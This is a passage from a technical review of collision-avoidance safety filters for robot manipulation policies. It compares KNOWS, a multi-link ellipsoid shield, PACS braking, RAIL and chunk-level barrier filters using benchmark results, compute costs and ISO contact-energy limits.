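| Goal | 90.0 → 30.5 | 79.0 → 86.0 | 9.0 → 63.5 |
| Long | 82.0 → 34.0 | 63.5 → 45.5 | 18.0 → 34.5 |

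In the Spatial suite, the unguarded robot finished the task despite a collision in 72% of episodes. KNOWS reduced that share by 60 points, to 12%, and raised the share of safe successes by 40 points, nearly quadrupling it. Overall task success therefore fell by 20 points.

Task success on the Long suite fell at every level: from 58.5% to 49.0% at Level I, from 47.0% to 35.0% at Level II, and from 63.5% to 45.5% at Level III. The attention signal may be part of the reason. In 80 Long episodes in which KNOWS only recorded attention and a fixed filter did the guarding, a randomly chosen successful episode had a higher attention density on the target early on than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. So the head points to the target least clearly in episodes where the policy tends to fail, which is also where KNOWS is most likely to block the target by mistake. Park and colleagues present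 the correlation as a useful warning signal and do not test this downside.

### The multi-link shield: one hazard, five ellipsoids

The multi-link shield finds its one hazard in the same way as AEGIS. After that, Agarwal follows the hazard by *optical flow*, a classical technique that estimates how small patches of an image shift between frames. The software places a grid of points on the hazard in the view of a fixed camera and keeps those whose depth agrees with the depth of the ellipsoid's centre. Every five control steps, or four times a second, it takes the median shift of these points. It then converts the shift to a position *c* in the room by assuming that the hazard stays at its original height, and moves the centre *p* of the ellipsoid by the same amount:

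$$p(t) = p(0) + \big(c(t) - c(0)\big)$$

Using only the change in *c* cancels any constant error in the conversion. If the shift is implausibly large, or the patch no longer looks like the hazard did at the start, the software leaves the ellipsoid in place and searches nearby for the hazard. The method suits a bottle that slides across the table, but its assumptions fail if someone lifts the bottle or tips it over.

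On the robot's side, one ellipsoid covers the gripper, one the wrist, and three overlapping ones the long forearm. Guarding the forearm is harder than guarding the gripper, because the policy commands only the gripper's motion *u*. The arm has seven joints, so many joint motions produce the same gripper motion. The shield assumes the one with the smallest joint velocities and predicts the velocity of each guarded ellipsoid *k* from it:

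$$v_k = J_k\, J_{\text{ee}}^{+}\, u$$

Here *J*ₖ is the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of ellipsoid *k*, and the pseudoinverse *J*ₑₑ⁺ converts the gripper's motion back into joint velocities. The prediction is linear in *u*, so each ellipsoid adds one linear constraint to the quadratic program from AEGIS. However, the simulated arm's controller can produce a different joint motion, so the forearm may not move as predicted.

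### Six ways for a hazard to move

Agarwal built a benchmark from SafeLIBERO scenes in which the hazard either stays still or follows a scripted path at 50 mm/s. A moving hazard moves away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and stops, shuttles back and forth over 300 mm, or circles with a radius of 25 mm. Each condition has 624 episodes. A collision is any displacement of the hazard by more than 1 mm from its scripted position.

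| Hazard motion | Collisions, without → with shield (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away 300 mm | 45.99 → 22.44 | 67.63 → 64.58 | 42.15 → 56.41 |
| Away 150 mm | 53.04 → 24.52 | 65.38 → 58.49 | 39.58 → 49.04 |
| Away 50 mm | 72.76 → 25.32 | 56.41 → 55.29 | 23.88 → 44.07 |
| Shuttle | 59.62 → 36.54 | 68.59 → 62.82 | 37.18 → 51.92 |
| Circle | 78.85 → 33.65 | 66.03 → 66.83 | 18.59 → 48.72 |
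| Stays put | 83.49 → 21.15 | 53.53 → 60.26 | 14.74 → 52.40 |
| **Mean** | **65.62 → 27.27** | **62.93 → 61.38** | **29.35 → 50.43** |

A hazard can be displaced without the arm touching it. The average falls from 53.85% to 13.17% if we count only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard.

Task success drops by 1.55 points on average with the shield, but the drop may be due to chance. Agarwal ran every episode both with and without the shield, which allows paired comparisons. Because episodes from the same scene resemble each other, the analysis treats the 17 scenes as the samples, and a permutation test on them finds no significant change. Agarwal also tested for equivalence, which would require the 90% confidence interval of the difference to lie within three points of zero. The interval extends beyond that range, so the results are consistent with anything from no loss in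 task success to a loss of more than three points.

The average also combines a gain with a loss. When the hazard is still, the shield raises task success by almost seven percentage points, much as AEGIS does. Across the five conditions with a moving hazard, task success falls from 64.8% to 61.6%. Among these, it rises only when the hazard circles, and only slightly.

On the same episodes, AEGIS averaged a 35.74% collision rate and a 44.90% safe success rate. The shield's collision rate was significantly lower than that of AEGIS, and its safe success rate was higher, but not significantly.

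### Safe failures

On the 1,600 static episodes, Agarwal compared the unshielded policy with a version of the shield that guards all five ellipsoids but keeps the hazard estimate fixed. The reported rates imply this breakdown:

| Outcome | Without shield (%) | With shield (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed, no collision | 15.1 | 52.9 |
| Completed, with a collision | 44.9 | 8.8 |
| Not completed, no collision (safe failure) | 1.5 | 21.9 |
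| Not completed, with a collision | 38.5 | 16.4 |

Task success is 60.0% in one column and 61.6% in the other. But with the shield, safe failures, in which the robot avoids the hazard but does not complete the task, rose from 1.50% to 21.94% of episodes. With moving hazards, safe failures averaged about 5% without the shield and 22% with it.

Most of these episodes probably replace worse ones, since failures with a collision fell by 22 points. But someone has to finish the task either way, and an operator who had tolerated minor collisions would now see many robots stop before finishing.

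The barrier changes about a quarter of all control steps, so in an average ten-action chunk, two or three actions differ from the policy's output. This share hardly depends on the threshold for counting a change as a correction. The shield also intervenes just as often when the policy runs in a faster, less exact configuration, which suggests that the layout of the scene determines how often it intervenes.

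### Where the remaining collisions come from

To find out what the shield still misses, Agarwal replaced parts of its perception with exact data from the simulator. These are the results for the hazard that moves away by 300 mm:

| What the shield knows about the hazard | Collisions (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Shape from cameras, position by optical flow | 22.44 |
| Shape from cameras, exact motion | 20.19 |
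| Exact shape, exact motion | 18.43 |

Perfect tracking would lower the collision rate by 2.25 percentage points, and perfect shapes would lower it by another 1.76. More than four-fifths of the collisions remain even when the shield has the hazard's exact position. Perception matters more in static scenes, where exact shapes cut the collision rate from 25.19% to 14.44%, though over half of the collisions still remain.

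More frequent tracking updates would not help much at this speed. The collision rate stays between 22.76% and 24.84% whether updates come every step or every 20 steps, and it climbs clearly only when they are 40 steps, or two seconds, apart. The tracked position is off by about 48 mm, but it is off by 37 mm even with exact motion, so most of the error comes from the original fit.

Agarwal does not break down the remaining 18%. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and neither does an object in the gripper. The held object may matter most. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that constrains hundreds of points on the surface of the arm and any object it holds. On SafeLIBERO, 91.2% of episodes were collision-free when the filter covered the held object, compared with 76.7% when it covered only the arm.

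But wider coverage brings more safe failures. Subtracting safe success from the share of episodes without a collision gives:

| Guard | Parts covered | No collision (%) | Safe success (%) | Safe failure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEGIS, run by Wilkinson and colleagues | gripper | 73.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| VLPSA | whole arm and held object | 91.2 | 52.1 | 39.1 |
| *WBAG* | whole arm and held object | 97.4 | 59.4 | 38.0 |

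The top two rows use the same protocol, but *WBAG* counts collisions differently. VLPSA prevented about two-thirds of the collisions that remained under AEGIS, but safe success did not rise because those episodes became safe failures. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, this happens when the filter pushes the policy off its path and the policy then tries to pick up an object that the filter blocks it from touching. In other cases, the robot would need a longer detour, and the policy has no plan for one.

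### Faster hazards

Neither KNOWS nor the multi-link shield takes the hazard's own speed into account. They know where it is, and they limit the arm's motion as if it were going to stay there. Suppose a hazard approaches the arm at speed *v*. The filter ensures only that the arm's own motion closes the gap *h* no faster than α*h*, so the true gap obeys

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h - v$$

A gap that starts positive can then fall as low as −*v*/α. With the shield's α of 10 per second and a hazard moving at 50 mm/s, this allows an overlap of up to 5 mm. The hazard moves another 12.5 mm between tracker updates. Both distances are small compared with the 48 mm position error. At 0.5 m/s, the speed of an unhurried hand movement, they would be 50 mm and 125 mm. The benchmark results therefore provide little evidence about people reaching across the table.

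VLPSA adds the missing term, ∂*h*/∂*t*, which is the change in the gap due to the obstacle's own motion. The filter runs 150 times a second on a map that two laser scanners and two stereo cameras refresh 40 times a second. Wilkinson and colleagues showed it on a real Franka arm, which completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace. They note that the map still lags behind an obstacle in proportion to the obstacle's speed, and that the joints are too slow to escape an obstacle that moves fast enough.

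### When no command satisfies the constraints

For both guards, standing still satisfies every constraint as long as no ellipsoids overlap in the model. The quadratic program can therefore have no solution only when ellipsoids overlap, for instance just after the tracker updates the hazard's estimated position to one that overlaps the forearm.

The arm can recover from an overlap with a hazard because the barrier condition forces it to back out. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) proves for a filter of this kind that the overlap shrinks at least exponentially while the program stays solvable. The program becomes unsolvable when constraints conflict, such as when a hazard sits between the gripper and forearm and each can only get clear by pushing the other into the hazard.

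KNOWS then stops the arm and passes on only the gripper command, whereas the multi-link shield executes the nominal action and logs the event. Stopping keeps the arm from adding speed to a collision, but doesn't move it out of the way of an approaching object. Logging helps engineers afterwards but provides no protection at the time. Agarwal lists a safe fallback as future work. Neither paper reports how often its fallback ran, so it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions the fallback accounts for.

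A guard that stops too readily can prevent collisions but leave the task unfinished. In *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, Guo and Kavraki (2026) tested RAIL, an older guard that replaces any action chunk that might cause a collision with a safe stopping motion. They ran it with the policy π0.5 on a pick-and-place task with one or three spheres in the way. The arm never touched a sphere, but it completed only 1% of the tasks with one sphere and none with three, compared with 30% and 4% without a guard. RAIL's backup controller ran the arm for 76% of the steps with one sphere and 83% with three. Its recovery routine aims for positions and does not cover the whole sequence of grasping and placing, which probably made the result worse.

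### Computing cost on the robot

KNOWS adds 49.3 ms to a control step that lasts 50 ms. Outlining the objects takes 19.3 ms, updating their positions 9.1 ms, identifying the target 9.4 ms and solving the quadratic program 11.4 ms. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 ms per policy call.

The guard's 49.3 ms per step is an average, so a step only slightly slower than that misses the 50 ms deadline for 20 Hz control. The policy also needs 243 ms per call, or about 30 ms per step when spread over eight actions. Running the policy and guard one after the other would take about 80 ms per step, so the system can hold 20 Hz only if they run in parallel. Park and colleagues measured these times on a workstation with two 96 GB graphics cards, one for the policy and one for the guard and simulator.

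The multi-link shield is much lighter, partly because it tracks one object where KNOWS tracks all of them. Agarwal ran everything on a laptop:

| Component | How often | Time (ms) | Energy above idle (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy (integrated GPU) | every 10 actions | 177.3 | 7.86 |
| Barrier program (CPU) | every step | 2.0 | 0.019 |
| Optical flow (CPU) | every 5 steps | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| Detector (integrated GPU) | once per episode | 458 | 19.7 |
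| Hazard naming (integrated GPU) | once per episode | 1,146 | 51.1 |

The barrier and tracker together take about 26 ms and 0.45 J per ten-action chunk, a small fraction of what the policy needs. Naming the hazard once uses as much energy as six or seven policy calls. On average, the computation is easily fast enough for 20 Hz control, but a robot that waits for each new chunk pauses for 177 ms each time.

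Agarwal had shortened the policy call from 343 ms by removing an unused camera input, reserving less space for text, and taking five flow-matching steps instead of the released version's ten. In the 300 mm condition, these changes made no significant difference to the unshielded policy. With the shield on, they lowered task success by 4.17 points and safe success by 3.53 points, both significant drops. This doesn't prove that the shield makes the changes more harmful, but it is a reason to test a policy with the guard running after trimming it to fit on a robot.

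### Sixteen episodes on a real arm

Agarwal also tried the shield on an SO-101, a small low-cost arm, with the same laptop. The robot had to place objects, such as a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. There were four tasks with four episodes each:

| | Without shield | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Placement completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

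Agarwal reports these counts without statistical tests, because there are few episodes and a hand-carried hazard never moves the same way twice. As a rough guide, Fisher's exact test, which treats the episodes as independent, gives p ≈ 0.01 for the contacts and p ≈ 0.7 for the placements. The drop in contacts is unlikely to be chance, unless the person happened to carry the hazard less aggressively in the shielded episodes. The two lost placements could easily be chance, and 16 episodes are too few to detect a ten-point drop in placement success. The counts also don't show how many of the 11 shielded placements were free of contact, which could be anywhere from 8 to 11.

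## PACS: braking along the policy's own path

PACS (path-consistent safety filtering) only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy chose, whereas KNOWS and the multi-link shield can push it sideways to avoid a hazard. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues designed PACS for diffusion policies and VLAs that work next to people (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025). They argue that pushing the arm off the policy's path often makes the task fail.

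### The case against swerving

People record demonstrations without a guard interfering, so the recordings contain few examples of an arm returning to its usual route from 10 cm to one side. A filter that makes the arm swerve around a person puts it in such an out-of-distribution state, where diffusion policies are especially prone to errors. The arm avoids the person but may never finish the task.

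Slowing down avoids this problem if the policy does not observe velocity. An arm that pauses halfway to a block is still in a position that the demonstrations cover. If the policy received joint velocities, standing still in mid-air could be an unfamiliar input. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policies on their real robot only camera images and joint angles. In simulation, the condition did not strictly hold, because the policy received the gripper's pose at the last two time steps and speed can be computed from those.

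### From action chunk to verified stop

The policy outputs a chunk of joint-angle changes. PACS adds them up, starting from the arm's current joint angles, to get a series of waypoints $\hat q_0, \dots, \hat q_h$. On the real robot it used the first six actions of each chunk, which cover 0.2 seconds. A planner then finds the fastest motion through the waypoints:

$$\min\; t_h \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(t_k) = \hat q_k \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, h$$

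The motion also has to respect the arm's limits on joint velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.

The resulting motion is $q(t) = p(s(t))$, where *p* is the path and *s* is how far the arm has moved along it. PACS changes only *s*, unlike a filter that makes the arm swerve, which changes *p*. All the joints slow down together, so the elbow and forearm stay on their intended paths too.

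A safety loop runs up to 1,000 times a second:

1. It reads the measured positions of people and other moving objects.
2. It takes the next short piece of the intended motion and appends a stopping motion along the same path.
3. It computes all the space the robot could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space each person or object could reach in the same time. Both are based on *reachable sets*, the sets of states a system can get into.
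4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm executes the piece of intended motion and keeps the new stopping motion in reserve. If they overlap, the arm executes the last stopping motion that passed the check. (Some tasks permit gentle contact, which relaxes this test.)

The arm can continue along its path once a check succeeds again. Meanwhile, the policy keeps receiving new images and outputs new chunks that start from the arm's current position. A braked arm therefore avoids the sideways error that a deflected arm carries through the rest of a chunk.

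Wilkinson and colleagues adopted part of this design for VLPSA, citing the risk that actions filtered one by one drift from the policy's plan. Their filter also joins the chunk into a continuous trajectory and pulls the arm towards it, but lets the arm leave it to avoid an obstacle.

PACS's planner can also make the arm move faster than the demonstrator did, which is riskier than braking. *RoboPace* (Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) kept the paths of π0.5-based policies on a two-armed robot and changed only the timing. In three contact-heavy tasks, such as stacking cups, the robot mostly failed when it moved as fast as its joints allowed. It succeeded in 64% of trials when it slowed near predicted contact, and in 44% when it moved slowly throughout.

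### Why a safe stop is always available

The proof that PACS is safe shows by induction that the arm has a verified stopping motion at every step. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. If it has a verified stopping motion at one step and the next check succeeds, it moves on with a new one. If the check fails, it executes the old one, which is still valid because its check allowed for everything a person could do until the arm came to rest.

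The method comes from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), which used it to guard a policy that learned by trial and error. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended it into SARA shield, which allows gentle contact. PACS adds the planner that turns a whole chunk into one motion.

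The proof assumes that the sensors locate every relevant person and object with a known maximum error and delay, that the arm follows its commands to within a known error, and that people move no faster than a set limit. Thumm and colleagues set this limit at 1.6 m/s for any body part approaching the robot. If the sensors miss a person or a hand approaches the robot at 2 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't cover people who walk into a robot that has already stopped.

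The speed limit determines how much room the robot needs. Römer and colleagues let the joints turn at up to 2 rad/s, with an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and a jerk limit of 400 rad/s³. If braking obeys the same limits, a joint at full speed needs

$$\frac{2}{10} + \frac{10}{400} = 0.225 \text{ s}$$

to stop. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 36 cm in that time. The arm therefore has to start braking when a hand is more than a third of a metre away, even if the hand is not moving. At 0.5 rad/s it needs only 0.075 seconds, in which the hand covers 12 cm, so a slower arm can work much closer to people.

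### Contact limits for people

PACS takes its constraints from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Under *speed and separation monitoring* (SSM), the robot must stop before a person can touch it. Under *power and force limiting* (PFL), contact is allowed if it is too gentle to cause pain or injury.

Römer and colleagues express the PFL limit as kinetic energy. Whenever contact is possible, the robot must satisfy

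$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \le T_{\text{safe}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T_{\text{safe}}}{m}}$$

Here *m* is the arm's *effective mass*, which is how heavy the arm feels to whatever it hits. It depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.26 kg for one pose of a Schunk arm. The speeds below assume 3 kg for illustration:

| Task and contact | Energy limit (J) | Highest speed at 3 kg (m/s) |
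| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, no contact allowed (SSM) | 0 | 0 |
| Handover, hand free to move (PFL) | 0.265 | 0.42 |
| Handover, hand clamped (PFL) | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Feeding, contact with the eye (PFL) | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The energy limit is about 19 times lower for a hand trapped against the table than for a free hand, because a trapped hand cannot give way. SARA shield chooses between the two limits by checking whether the robot could pinch a body part against a fixed surface or between two of its own links.

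The standard's limits apply to blunt contact, so for edges and other sharp shapes Thumm and colleagues used results from injury experiments. They also criticise a rule in the 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations, that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. A 3 kg mass moving at that speed has 0.094 J of kinetic energy, almost seven times the table's limit for a clamped hand. SARA shield limits only the initial impact. Once a hand is trapped, a separate routine has to detect the contact and relieve the pressure.

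The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 keeps both modes. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the content of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218-2, which lists SSM, PFL and hand-guided control as types of collaboration. The Robot Report notes that requirements for the robot itself went into Part 1. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the revision also spells out functional-safety requirements. A proof about the braking algorithm is therefore probably not enough for compliance, because the tracking sensors and the computer that runs the checks would also have to be reliable.

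The two modes also differ in how much they slow the robot. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, and simulated a robot moving back and forth on a fixed route through the same workspace. With SSM based on reachable sets, the robot covered 59.2% of the distance it would have covered without a guard. With SARA shield and a blunt tool, it covered 92.6%. With a cruder form of SSM, which stopped the robot whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base, it covered only 6.8%.

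### Simulated tasks with a moving sphere

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a sphere that moved across the table in set patterns. The barrier filter in the comparison follows *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (2022). Each entry is the share of 100 episodes in which the robot completed the task:

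| Set-up | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original controller, no guard | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS controller, guard off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS one action at a time, SSM | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| PACS, SSM | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, PFL | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

With the same controller, turning the guard on changed average success from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.72. These differences are within chance, so the braking itself did not measurably reduce success. When PACS treated each action as a separate target, as earlier shields do, instead of planning over the whole chunk, average success was 28 points lower in both modes.

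The fall in success from 0.91 to 0.70 comes from the change of controller. The original controller accepts gripper movements directly, while the PACS controller first converts them into joint angles. Römer and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to small errors in this conversion. The results fit this explanation, since success fell by 40 points on the nut task, which needs the most precision, and by only 8 on the cube task.

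But the original controller also ran eight actions per chunk at 50 ms intervals, whereas the PACS controller ran two at 100 ms intervals and changed their timing. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the conversion. Anyone adding PACS to a policy that commands gripper movements can expect some loss from the new controller, even if the guard never brakes.

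### Tests on a real arm

The real robot was a Franka FR3 arm with policies that output joint-angle changes directly, so it needed no conversion. In the sorting task, it put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones. In the handover task, it took blocks from a moving hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Römer and colleagues ran a diffusion policy on all three tasks and a small VLA, SmolVLA, on the handover:

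| Task and policy | Task success, guard off → on | Time in violation, guard off → on (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 → 0.80 | 67 → 0 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 → 0.97 | 32 → 0 |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 → 0.80 | 41 → 0 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 → 0.63 | 85 → 0 |
| **Average** | **0.79 → 0.80** | **56 → 0** |

With 30 runs per entry, the averages correspond to 95 successes out of 120 without the guard and 96 with it. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but these counts are still consistent with a true loss of up to nine percentage points. The test is too small to confirm Römer and colleagues' prediction that the success rate would change by at most five points.

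The 56% is the share of time in which the robot and a person could have collided, under worst-case assumptions, with more energy than the task allowed, whether or not they touched. Every unguarded run contained at least one such violation, so safe success without the guard was zero. The guard enforces the same condition that the experiment scores, so its zero violations show that it worked as designed. They are not comparable with the collision rates on SafeLIBERO, which count objects the robot actually disturbed.

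Römer and colleagues also tested the barrier filter on the sorting task. The robot succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.007 by Fisher's exact test, assuming 30 runs each). Successful runs took 32.6 seconds on average with PACS and 35.8 with the barrier filter.

In a version of the task without a person, PACS took 21.7 seconds, 11 seconds less than in the shared workspace. Some of that difference must be due to braking, but exactly how much is unclear because the blocks also started from the same positions every time in this version. The planner saved time. Without it, the robot took 25.2 seconds, with the same 93% success rate.

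### RAIL: stopping off the path

The closest earlier guard is *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), which nearly always left π0.5's task unfinished in Guo and Kavraki's test. Like PACS, it uses reachable sets and keeps a stopping motion in reserve. RAIL computes the whole volume the arm would sweep through during the actions it is about to run. If that volume is clear and the planner can find a safe stopping motion from the end of those actions, the arm runs them. If not, the arm follows the stopping motion from the previous round.

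Unlike PACS, RAIL can leave the policy's path to stop. Its optimiser looks for any safe stopping motion, typically one close to the policy's plan. RAIL assumes that obstacles stay still, and on a real arm it needed 0.42 seconds per plan, so it can't react to a moving hand the way PACS does.

Jung and colleagues tested it in simulation on picking up a can from a cluttered table and placing it in a bin:

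| Policy | Task success, without → with RAIL (%) | Safe success (%) | Average episode length (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion policy | 78 → 68 | 58 → 68 | 723 → 1,385 |
| ACT | 74 → 58 | 62 → 58 | 1,435 → 1,294 |

Römer and colleagues cite RAIL as an example of a filter that causes a notable drop in task performance. Task success did drop, but safe success with the diffusion policy rose by ten points. Episodes with that policy took nearly twice as long, which Jung and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy and the filter often worked against each other.

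The result also depends on how many actions RAIL checks at once. Jung and colleagues trained eight versions of each policy and measured the change in safe success. With the diffusion policy, the average gain was 9.25 points when the arm ran 8 actions per chunk and 2.25 points when it ran 16. With ACT, safe success rose by 2.00 points with 8 actions per chunk and fell by 7.20 with 16. This is probably because one unsafe action makes RAIL reject the whole chunk, so it discards more good actions when chunks are longer.

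### Why a barrier filter can help in one test and hurt in another

The barrier filter did badly in Römer and colleagues' tests, yet AEGIS, which uses the same kind of barrier condition, raised task success on SafeLIBERO. The two results are compatible. Let *s* be the success rate without a guard, *l* the share of those successes that the filter ruins, and *r* the share of failures that it rescues. Then

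$$\text{success with the guard} = s(1-l) + (1-s)\,r$$

In Hu and colleagues' full-motion test, success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, so AEGIS must have turned at least 23% of the failures into successes. In Römer and colleagues' simulation, success fell from 0.70 to 0.04, so the filter must have turned at least 94% of the successes into failures. By the same calculation, it turned at least 43% of the successes into failures for sorting on the real arm.

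Part of the difference is that collisions often make the task fail on SafeLIBERO, so preventing them can raise task success. In the PACS tests, the unguarded robot usually finished the task despite violating the constraint, so even a perfect filter could have raised success only a little.

Römer and colleagues attribute the many successes that the barrier filter turned into failures to the filter pushing the arm into out-of-distribution states. They plotted the gripper's path in randomly chosen sorting runs. With the filter, the gripper often left the region covered by the training data, and the policy did not recover.

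Huang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PACS, tested this explanation more directly by changing the training data. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but had people complete the task along curved routes and routes shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle present. If unfamiliar states cause the failures, a policy trained on these demonstrations should cope better with a filter that swerves. Both VLAs they tested did, with safe success of up to 90%. So the loss in task success depends on the training data as well as on the filter.

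There are other possible reasons for the gap between the AEGIS and PACS tests, but they are inferences that no experiment has isolated:

- **A moving hazard.** AEGIS steers past an ellipsoid that stays still. A moving sphere or hand can push the arm off its path again and again, even when the arm is waiting.
- **More cautious constraints.** Römer and colleagues held their barrier filter to the SSM constraint, which allows for where an object could go next. This may have forced the arm into wider detours.
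- **More of the arm.** AEGIS guards only the gripper. When Wilkinson and colleagues re-tested it, task success rose from 49.1% to 68.1%, but their own whole-arm filter reached only 55.5%. In the Object suite, AEGIS raised success from 49.5% to 68.2%, while the whole-arm filter lowered it to 39.0%. The two filters also differ in other respects.
- **Tuning.** The barrier filter lifted the cube in only 11% of episodes, which is so low that the settings may have suited the task badly. The team that built PACS also set up this comparison.

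Broad pretraining alone probably does not explain the gap. The AEGIS tests used π0.5, which was trained on far more data than Römer and colleagues' diffusion policies, but a barrier filter also eliminated most of π0.5's successes in Huang and colleagues' drawer test.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the same learned barrier raised a robot's task success from some starting positions but sometimes drove the policy out of distribution from another.

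Barrier filters are likely to lower task success when the unguarded policy usually succeeds and has had little training in recovering from detours. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that they lower it.

The barrier condition doesn't have to make a robot swerve, either. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars but fixes the steering at the planned value, so the filter can change only the acceleration:

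$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a - a_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition, with steering } \delta = \delta_{\text{nom}}$$

The car then brakes along its planned path, much as PACS brakes an arm.

### An obstacle that stays put

Braking works when the hazard goes away. If a hand reaches in, takes a block and withdraws, the arm carries on. If a bottle stands across the path, or a person rests a hand on the box the robot is trying to fill, PACS stops the arm, which may then wait until the bottle or hand is moved. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving hazards and leave stationary obstacles to future work, so it would be a poor match for SafeLIBERO's Level II, which puts an obstacle across the arm's path.

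A stopped arm can still get past the obstacle if the next chunk from a diffusion or flow-matching policy takes a different route. Jung and colleagues saw this at a narrow gap, where the diffusion policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans until it produced one that RAIL accepted. But this works only if the policy has learned a route that avoids the obstacle. To get the arm past an obstacle reliably, a guard has to change the path in the chunk itself.

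## Constraints on a whole action chunk: filtering after generation and steering during it

Before the robot runs a chunk, a guard can correct its path either during generation or once the chunk is finished. Either way, the correction covers all the actions together, whereas AEGIS's barrier program covers only the next action.

### Four actions and a box

When a filter corrects one action in a chunk, the later actions still follow the path the policy planned before the correction. A filter that checks one action at a time also doesn't use the later actions, which the policy has already output, to predict collisions.

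For example, suppose the gripper is a point and the policy outputs four displacements of 2 cm each, straight ahead. A box blocks the path from 4.5 cm to 7.5 cm ahead of the gripper's starting position. It extends 1 cm to the left of the path and much further to the right.

| Action | Policy's output | Corrected one at a time | Corrected as a chunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 cm ahead | 2 cm ahead | 2 cm ahead, 0.33 cm left |
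| 2 | 2 cm ahead | 2 cm ahead | 2 cm ahead, 0.33 cm left |
| 3 | 2 cm ahead | 0.5 cm ahead | 2 cm ahead, 0.33 cm left |
| 4 | 2 cm ahead | 0 | 2 cm ahead |
| **End** | 8 cm ahead, through the box | 4.5 cm ahead, against the box | 8 cm ahead, 1 cm left |

The one-at-a-time filter limits motion towards the nearest surface, which is straight ahead. It leaves the first two actions unchanged and then stops the gripper at the box, where the arm will probably stay deadlocked.

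The chunk-level filter adds up the displacements and finds that the third position, 6 cm ahead, lies inside the box. The shortest way out is 1 cm to the left. If *d* is the sideways change to each action, the filter solves

$$\min\; d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \ge 1$$

The optimal solution spreads the detour evenly over the first three actions, so the gripper starts to turn while the box is still 4.5 cm away.

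This solution has two weaknesses. The filter checks only the positions at the end of each action, so the straight line between the second and third positions still clips the corner of the box by 2.5 mm. Real filters therefore need a safety margin. The gripper also ends up 1 cm to the left of where the policy's original actions would have put it. The filter minimises changes to the displacements, so its objective does not correct this offset.

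### LIBERO-Safety: correcting the finished chunk

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, describe a filter of this kind. It takes the policy's chunk of *H* actions and solves one optimisation problem for all of them:

$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \|u_k - u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|^2 + \rho \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \xi_k$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k) - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

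Here *z* is the predicted state of the robot after each action, and *h* is the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. The first sum keeps the actions close to the policy's output. The second penalises abrupt changes between consecutive actions, because Cui and colleagues found that filtering actions one at a time tends to produce jerky corrections.

The *slack* ξ relaxes the barrier condition, with a penalty set by ρ. If *h* is 2 cm and γ is 0.5, the next state must normally have *h* of at least 1 cm, but a slack of 0.4 cm lowers this to 0.6 cm. Slack lets the solver find a solution even when an obstacle is too close to avoid, so the filter rarely needs a fallback. But that solution may take the arm into the safety margin or even into the obstacle. Cui and colleagues write that the constraint keeps the robot in the safe set over the whole chunk, which is true only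 when every slack is zero.

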